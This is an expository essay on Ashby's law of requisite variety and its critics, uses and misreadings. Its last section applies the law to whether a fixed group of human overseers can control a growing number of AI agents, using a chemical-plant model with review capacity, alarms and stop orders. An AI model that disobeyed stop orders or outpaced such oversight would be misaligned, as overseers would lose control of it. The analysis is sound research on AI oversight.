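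Extra variety helps a system only if something connects that variety to the disturbances. This counts against the advice in Heylighen and Joslyn's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 1993, revised 2001) that a system should always try to maximise its internal variety, because the disturbances it may meet are unlimited.

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, had already published a closely related result. In Theorem 10 of his *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), an observer sees both the message sent over a noisy channel and the message received, and sends corrections over a second channel. Shannon proved that the corrections can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if and only if the second channel's capacity at least equals the uncertainty the noise leaves about the message sent.

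Shannon's example shows how to measure that uncertainty. If a source sends 1,000 binary digits a second and noise reverses one in a hundred, there are about ten errors a second, but the correction channel has to carry about 81 bits a second because it must indicate where the errors are.

Ashby matched the noise to his disturbance and the correction channel to his regulator. The message to be protected becomes a constant, such as a steady temperature. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted 1991), he wrote that he noticed the connection only after finding the law.

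Later writers often treat the two results as equivalent. Ryan calls the law a restatement of Shannon's theorem, and Krippendorff's *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, calls the theorem "an isomorph" of the law. The match is close only for the negative half of the theorem, where Shannon's proof subtracts the capacity of the correction channel from the uncertainty, much as Ashby subtracts $V_R$ from $V_D$. The positive half has no counterpart in the law, because Shannon's engineer can design a code that uses the correction channel fully, while Ashby's regulator must work with a fixed table.

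### The regulator as a channel

The link with Shannon allowed Ashby to state the law as a limit on communication: a regulator can do no more regulating than its capacity as a channel allows. One of his exercises concerns a ship. The telegraph from bridge to engine-room can order any of nine speeds, at most once every five seconds, and the wheel can set any of fifty rudder positions each second. The total capacity is

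$$\frac{\log_2 9}{5} + \log_2 50 \approx 0.63 + 5.64 \approx 6.3\ \text{bits a second}.$$

Ashby concluded that gusts, traffic and shoals do not usually produce more than 6.3 bits of disturbance a second, because these controls are normally sufficient in practice. The estimate covers only disturbances that call for different orders from the bridge, so it excludes small waves that the hull rides over.

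The limit applies to the information a regulator receives as well as to what it sends out. In another exercise, a general faces an army that can manoeuvre with a variety of ten million bits a day. His signallers can bring him at most 576,000 bits a day, about a seventeenth of what he needs for complete regulation. Better intelligence would not be enough, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

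The game also lets R see D's move before the outcome is settled, an advantage that many regulators lack. A thermostat reacts to a cold flask only once the water has begun to cool, and the homeostat changed its settings only after a magnet had swung too far. Ashby pointed out that such a regulator can't be perfect. It gets its information about the disturbance from the variable it is holding steady, so if it held that variable exactly constant, it would get no information.

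### What the law does not state

Meeting the law's condition is necessary for success but does not ensure it. In the table above, R has enough variety to reduce the outcomes to two, but only to the pairs 0 and 3, 1 and 4, or 2 and 5. If the acceptable outcomes are 0 and 1, R fails whenever D picks row 4 or 5, because those rows contain neither outcome. A regulator may also fail to use the variety it has. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates what a system can do from what it will do, and applies the law only to the second.

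The law does not guarantee a good outcome. In Ashby's first table, R could force any of three outcomes, *a*, *b* or *c*, whatever D did. Someone who gives R orders can therefore get whichever of the three he wants, and the better R is as a regulator, the more completely that person controls the outcome. Ashby assumed throughout the book that "outside considerations" had already fixed the goal.

The law is most often misread as a claim about the relative size of a regulator and what it regulates. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) extends the law to the claim that a controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls, and *Complexity Control* (2024) presents a similar claim as Ashby's law itself. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives the correct inequality but explains it as a comparison between the regulator's state space and its environment's.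 *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of Ashby's 1968 text on the law, says more generally that many references to the law distort what he wrote.

Ashby had written in 1956 that the main difficulty in regulating a large system is usually the variety of the disturbances, and that size is "in itself, irrelevant". He thought that people blame size because it is easy to see and tends to go with variety. A system with many parts has more parts whose starting state is uncertain, and more through which outside influences can enter. But a large system does not always present much variety to its regulator. A tank of water has an astronomical number of molecular states, yet a switch with two positions can control its temperature, because nearly all the differences between those states have no effect on what the switch should do.

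A fairer complaint is that the law ignores scale. It only counts possible disturbances, so a breeze and a hurricane count as one each. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) calls this a key limitation and proposes a version that tracks the scale to which information applies.

### When the regulator falls short

Ashby wanted the law to change how people approach very large systems. He compared it with Ronald Fisher's finding that there is a maximum amount of information a statistician can get from a given set of data. People had previously assumed that a cleverer statistician could always get more. Likewise, an ecologist with a fixed capacity can choose whether to use it to control a disease's outbreaks or its spread, or to control viruses or bacteria, but cannot do everything.

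Someone with too little capacity to regulate a system has three options. The first is to accept a wider range of outcomes, which Ashby thought a rather trivial solution. The second is to enlarge the regulator. The third is to discover that, because of some constraint, the disturbances vary less than previously supposed. If the regulator can't be enlarged and the standard can't be lowered, this third option is what Ashby called "the would-be regulator's only hope".

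The constraint Ashby studied most closely was repetition. Suppose that each minute a draught, sunshine or a cold object may disturb a water bath, and that each disturbance needs its own response. Four hundred disturbances can come in $3^{400}$ different sequences, or about $7\times10^{190}$. Full regulation requires as many sequences of responses, far too many for anyone to write out in advance. But a machine can produce them all by following three rules, one for each kind of disturbance.

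The law still applies, because the machine needs three responses available each time, or about 1.58 bits, which comes to 634 bits over the whole run. But three lines are enough to specify a regulator that can produce $3^{400}$ sequences of responses. These three rules work because the right response to a draught is the same whenever the draught comes. They would fail if the right response depended on everything that had happened earlier.

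### The bacterium with two actions

Heylighen and Joslyn conclude that a popular version of the law, in which the regulator must have at least as much variety as the disturbances, does not hold in general. Their apparent counterexample is a bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons. It can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it copes with an environment full of different dangers and opportunities.

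Critics are right about the popular version of the law, which leaves out the absorption term. With that term included, the law is compatible with a bacterium that has only two actions. Many different arrangements of food and poison leave the bacterium alive without any particular response to each. Among the remaining differences, what matters to its movement is mainly whether conditions are getting better or worse, and two actions are enough to respond to that.

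The bacterium also benefits from constraint. Dissolved substances spread out, so their concentrations usually change gradually from place to place, and conditions at one moment are a fairly good guide to conditions at the next. If food and poison were scattered at random, its two actions would be much less useful. Like the water bath, the bacterium also responds repeatedly, and a hundred choices between two actions make $2^{100}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{30}$.

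This defence lets anyone reconcile the law with any case by deciding after the event how much the environment absorbed and which disturbances really counted as different. Dewhurst makes a related criticism in *The Status of Requisite Variety* (1991), calling Ashby's principle "a limited tautology" rather than a generally applicable law, and warning that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss other ways of building a controller.

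Ashby wrote that the law of requisite variety "owes nothing to experiment" and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square but three can't. He thought it hardly worth stating in simple cases, such as a press photographer who needs twenty camera settings for twenty subjects that differ in light and distance. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls it a very simple theorem with "truly profound consequences".

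The law of requisite variety is a tautology, which is no fault in a theorem, and the examples of the ship and the general show that it can yield definite answers. It does so when someone has estimated the disturbances, the absorption and the regulator's capacity separately, before seeing whether the regulation works. This is easy for the water bath, because Ashby specified the three disturbances himself. For an economy or an epidemic, someone would first have to decide which disturbances need different responses, and the law does not include a method for deciding.

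## How the law has been used in arguments about regulating complex systems, 1959–2026

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, applied the law to companies in *Cybernetics and Management* (1959) and later books. He started from the fact that far more can go wrong in a company than its managers can attend to. Managers can reduce the variety that reaches them through summary reports, standard products and rules about which problems to pass upwards. They can also amplify their own variety by delegating and by setting policies that settle many cases at once.

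Beer tried this on a national scale in Chile between 1971 and 1973. In Project Cybersyn, nationalised factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, and a computer program checked them for unusual changes. Beer's design alerted the factory first, and higher levels only if the trouble went on too long.

A summary report gives a manager less to read, but the disturbances in the factory vary as much as before. The report is therefore safe only if the missing details needed no response or if somebody lower down responds to them. If each of a hundred factories meets one of eight problems a day, and each problem needs its own answer, the answers require 3 bits per factory, or 300 bits a day. A director who deals personally with ten factories supplies 30 of those bits, and people on the spot must supply the other 270. Beer accepted this, and it is one reason he wanted local units to have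 a good deal of freedom.

Beer also thought that the variety of managers and the variety of what they manage tend to become equal whatever anyone does, and that the manager's job is to bring this about "with minimum damage to people and to cost". Davies (2026) quotes this remark in *nice way and nasty way*, in notes for a theory of history, and gives Ashby's law its common wording, that a controller has to be "at least as complex" as whatever it controls.

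Ashby's inequality includes a term for the disturbances that need different responses, but none for the complexity of the system, as the example of the water tank and its two-position switch showed. The inequality also does not imply that the regulator's variety will come to equal that of the disturbances. If the regulator has too little variety, the outcomes vary more, and this can continue for centuries.

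Davies says that when a system outgrows its controller, the controller can become smarter, make the system simpler, or stop trying to control it in such detail. Ashby had also listed a larger regulator and a wider range of outcomes, but his third option was the hope of discovering that the disturbances already varied less than people supposed. By making the system simpler, Davies means forcing the disturbances to vary less, and gives industrialisation as the example. This is a useful addition to Ashby's list despite the faulty wording.

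### Must a regulator be a model?

Near the end of his career, Ashby also argued that good regulators need models. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that a regulator must model the system it regulates to do so well. If they were right, a brain that regulates well must learn by forming models of its surroundings. They hoped to found a "theoretical neurology" on this result.

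In their set-up, the system is in some state $s$, the regulator makes a move $r$, and $s$ and $r$ together determine the outcome $z$. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each state. It is optimal if the entropy of the outcomes, $H(Z)$, is as low as possible.

The proof has two steps. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes makes a move that leads to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes one that leads to $z_2$. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already commoner overall would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower the entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. All the moves it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Since they are interchangeable, the designer can keep one and drop the rest. What remains is a fixed function,

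$$r = h(s).$$

The simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state of the system with the same action. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

This result is much weaker than the title. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, though they called these "unnecessarily complex". In their abstract they claim an isomorphism, a one-to-one match, but $h$ can send many states to the same move. If one move gives the desired outcome in every state, the simplest optimal regulator always makes that move, so a switch fixed in the right position counts as a model of the system it controls.

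Low entropy is also an odd test of a good regulator. Conant and Ashby began with a hunter shooting at a pheasant and defined success as a hit, but then judged the regulator by how predictable its outcomes were. A hunter who misses every time passes that test, because his outcomes have zero entropy. A comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of *fixing the good regulator theorem* objects to the switch from success to predictability. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result "correct but trivial", which seems fair.

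### Repairs to the theorem

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, pointed out that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. He instead gave the regulator an input $X$, such as instrument readings. If $X$ determines the state exactly, the simplest optimal regulator still acts as a function of the state. If it doesn't, and the regulator maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes) instead of minimising entropy, its action depends only on the probability of each state given $X$. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also allows for chance in the outcome.

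Such a regulator need only behave as if it had worked out the state. Internally, it could be a table that lists a move for each reading. To show when a regulator must contain a model, Wentworth had the information arrive in two stages. The regulator sees $X$, stores a summary $M$, and later receives $Y$, which determines the decision it has to make.

A ship's navigator who takes sightings at noon and gets orders at midnight is in this situation. A note of the heading is enough if the ship has only one possible destination, but if it may be ordered to any port, the note has to contain everything the navigator learned from the sightings about the ship's position.

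Wentworth proved that $M$ must then be equivalent to the probabilities of the states given $X$, provided that $M$ is as small as it can be while still allowing the best decision every time. A minimal summary does not distinguish readings that imply the same probabilities, because the best decisions are the same for all of them. Wentworth assumed that the range of possible decisions is wide enough that readings implying different probabilities have different best decisions for at least one possible $Y$, so the summary has to distinguish them.

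This is a model in the ordinary sense, but the conditions are hard to meet. The homeostat does not meet them, because it stops at the first setting that keeps it stable instead of searching for the best one.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, took a different approach because artificial life researchers had built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Their test of regulation is close to Ashby's 1952 definition of survival. An observer specifies a "good set" of joint states of the agent and its environment, and the agent regulates if that set contains a group of states that the agent and environment never leave once they enter it.

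Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment, where a belief is a set of possibilities that the agent updates consistently with its sensory input. The model depends partly on the observer, and it may be trivial, since an agent that never needs to tell one situation from another can have the same belief all the time. Allowing trivial models removes the counterexamples and keeps the slogan true, but makes it much weaker. An engineer who knows only that something regulates well cannot conclude that it contains anything worth calling a model.

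In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) applied the 1970 theorem to world models, the compressed internal representations that some AI systems use to predict their surroundings. The paper appeared in *Philosophical Transactions A* in May 2026. Its final abstract, as reproduced in JOPRO's *Royal Society Philosophical Transactions A* (2026), describes the theorem as a "potential approach" to building world models.

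Alicea and colleagues recognise that regulation has limits. In their avalanche example, signals from the system pile up and reach the regulator in unpredictable bursts. Each burst drives the regulator away from its set point, and it recovers only if the next comes late enough. But they describe good regulation as a one-to-one mapping between regulator and system, which is more than Conant and Ashby proved. They also treat a regulator with 20 states facing a system with three as a case of variety "destroyed". Ashby used the phrase for a successful regulator's effect on outcomes, and spare moves never raise his lower limit on the variety of those outcomes.

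### Organisations and a test on water supplies

Organisation theorists have mostly used the law to argue about organisational structure. The abstract of *Complexity* (2012) cites it in concluding that classical hierarchical control is inadequate for complex work. The law supports this conclusion only with the further premise that hierarchies have less capacity than the alternatives, because Ashby's inequality concerns a regulator's capacity, not its reporting structure. In *When organisations and ecosystems interact*, McKelvey, Lichtenstein and Andriani (2012) moved towards a new "law of requisite fractality" for firms, which Ashby's counting argument does not support.

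Max Boisot and Bill McKelvey used the law more carefully in 2011, when they turned it into a diagram called the Ashby Space. Garcia, Deslatte and colleagues adapted the diagram for water supply in *Design for Dynamic Fitness* (2026). The vertical axis shows the complexity of the conditions, the horizontal axis shows the diversity of responses, and a boundary marks what the organisation can afford. A utility facing harder conditions can carry on with its old routines, add responses by trial and error until the money runs out, or study the new conditions and add only the responses they call for. Unlike the common wording of the law, this version recognises that some of the variety in the environment is noise, and that an organisation able to identify the noise needs fewer responses.

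Garcia and colleagues then compared the idea with the records of 16 American urban water utilities, mainly from 1990 to 2024. They classed each city's water system by its climate and the diversity of its sources, and each utility's institutions by how much freedom the rules left it. They expected tightly constrained institutions to suit simple conditions, and more flexible ones to be needed in complex conditions without doing harm in simple ones. They also listed 15 responses to droughts and judged whether each had worked. Sorting those responses by their categories gives this:

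| Institutions | Water system | Responses | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Complex | 3 | 3 |
| Flexible | Simple | 7 | 2, and 1 unknown |
| Constrained | Complex | 5 | 4 |
| Constrained | Simple | 0 | – |

The three successes in the top row (Boston, Phoenix and Santa Rosa) fit the hypothesis, but the rest of the table gives it little support. Constrained utilities with complex systems should have struggled but succeeded four times out of five, while four of the five known failures came from Charlotte and Harrisburg, which had simple systems and flexible institutions. Garcia and colleagues suggest that San Antonio, one of the constrained successes, may work like a flexible utility because it has to take part in planning for its aquifer. That may be true, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis because the explanation was added after the result was known.

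The study covers only fifteen responses from nine cities and does not allow for how bad each drought was, so it cannot settle much. Nor could it refute the law, which allows for a city having enough variety and using it badly, as Charlotte may have done. Such a study can test whether a particular measure of an organisation's variety predicts anything, but this measure has not yet been shown to do so.

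### The law in writing about AI

Much recent writing on AI starts from the common wording of the law. *The problem of generative AI from a cybernetics perspective* (2024) takes the law to mean that a less complex system cannot regulate a more complex one, and describes chatbots as machines that amplify variety. Under a more accurate statement of the law, this amplification is still a concern, but only where the added variety requires different responses. For example, if chatbots let every applicant send an office a hundred different letters, the office needs more capacity only to the extent that the letters need different replies.

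*Reframing AI Loss of Control* makes requisite variety one of four requirements for being in control, along with the ability to set goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and subsystems whose goals do not conflict. It distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do. For example, a heater may be able to run at full power but never do so because of how its owner has set it. The paper also describes a trade-off in which rules that keep a subordinate's goals in line usually reduce the range of things the subordinate can respond to. For instance, if a delivery company dictates every turn, its drivers will be obedient but unable to get around a closed road.

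The same paper stretches the law when it treats a heater too weak for a blizzard as lacking variety. A heater with a thousand settings has plenty of variety, but it fails if they are all too low to warm the room in that weather, and adding another thousand low settings would not help.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* turns the law into a design rule for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and acts over many steps. The variety of the agent's outputs and the variety of its internal states must both be at least as great as the variety of its environment. Taking the smaller of the two is sound, for the same reason that Ashby's general needed both signallers and time to dictate orders. An agent with a hundred tools gains little from them if it cannot tell which situation it is in. But the rule asks too much by counting the whole variety of the environment, including differences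 that make no difference to the task. (The paper also borrows ultrastability, but has the agent revise its limits, whereas Ashby's machine kept its limits and changed its settings.)

### Can a fixed number of people oversee a growing number of agents?

A common argument is that a fixed group of human overseers cannot regulate AI agents that multiply quickly, because the agents will have more variety than the overseers. Whether the law supports this depends on Ashby's table of outcomes, which shows the result of each combination of a disturbance and a regulator's response.

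Suppose that a chemical plant has one AI agent running each of its processes, and that every hour each agent pushes its process off course in one of four ways. These pushes are the disturbances, the overseers' orders are the responses, and the resulting states of the processes are the outcomes. For a single agent:

| Agent's push | Cool | Heat | Add alkali | Add acid | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
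| Too hot | **normal** | very hot | hot, alkaline | hot, acid | idle |
| Too cold | very cold | **normal** | cold, alkaline | cold, acid | idle |
| Too acid | cold, acid | hot, acid | **normal** | very acid | idle |
| Too alkaline | cold, alkaline | hot, alkaline | very alkaline | **normal** | idle |

If the overseers have no Stop order, no outcome appears twice in any column, so the condition for Ashby's proof holds and every push needs its own correction. Doing nothing is no better, since it leaves four different states. With $N$ agents, the disturbances have a variety of $2N$ bits an hour.

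Let there be 100 overseers who can each review 30 agents an hour. They find out what an agent has done only by reviewing it, so 3,000 reviews can lead to at most $4^{3000}$ different sets of orders, or 6,000 bits. A thousand agents produce 2,000 bits an hour, which leaves plenty to spare. Four thousand produce 8,000, and then

$$V_O \ge 8{,}000 - 6{,}000 = 2{,}000\ \text{bits an hour}.$$

That is equivalent to a thousand agents with nobody correcting them, and the overseers cannot reduce it, however they choose which agents to review. The argument is sound on these assumptions, and how fast the agents multiply affects only when the overseers fall behind.

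If the overseers also have the Stop order and an idle process is acceptable, the column condition fails, because the Stop column contains the same outcome four times. A single order that stops the whole plant gives the same result for all $4^N$ combinations of pushes. In the version of the law that allows for repeated outcomes, this repetition removes all $2N$ bits, and the lower limit disappears however few overseers there are.

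A plant that never runs is useless, so suppose instead that the agents are usually on course and that an alarm sounds when any of them is not. One bit an hour, meaning run or stop, is then enough to ensure that the plant is always either running normally or idle. But the plant loses more production the more agents it has. If each agent independently goes off course once in a thousand hours, a plant with 1,000 agents runs in about 37 per cent of hours, and one with 4,000 in about 2 per cent.

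Stopping only the faulty processes avoids most of that loss. Because nearly all the agents are on course at any moment, this takes only about 46 bits an hour for 4,000 agents. Choosing the right correction for each fault would take about 54, and both figures are far below the overseers' 6,000. But the alarm now has to check 4,000 processes an hour, which the overseers could not do, so it does much of the regulating in their place.

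Which of these calculations fits a real case depends partly on whether stopping is acceptable. It usually is for an agent drafting a report, but not for one running a patient's ventilator. Stop also belongs in the table only if the overseers can bring it about, so the order must arrive before any damage that stopping cannot undo, and the agents must obey it. The error rate and the reliability of the alarm matter too.

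It also matters whether the agents go wrong independently. If all 4,000 are copies of one model and make the same mistake in the same hour, their combined variety is 2 bits instead of 8,000, and one correction sent to all of them is enough. Adding more copies then increases the damage from a missed error but doesn't make the overseers' choice any harder.

People disagree about whether the law adds anything to such arguments. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* uses it to explain a predictable failure, in which a person overseeing an assembly process too complex for them cannot decide what to do and does nothing. Dewhurst's complaint that the law is a tautology applies here if nobody measured the person's capacity before the failure. According to *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, an observer must first name the variables to monitor and the values that require action, because a system's state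 is relative to what its controller cares about.

An argument that only compares the complexity of people with that of AI skips this step, and without a table, "variety" is just a metaphor for being outmatched. An overseer who has a table can use the law to calculate a number to plan by, such as the 3,000 agents at which the plant's reviewers reach their limit. But most of the dispute is about what goes into the table, especially whether it has a Stop column.
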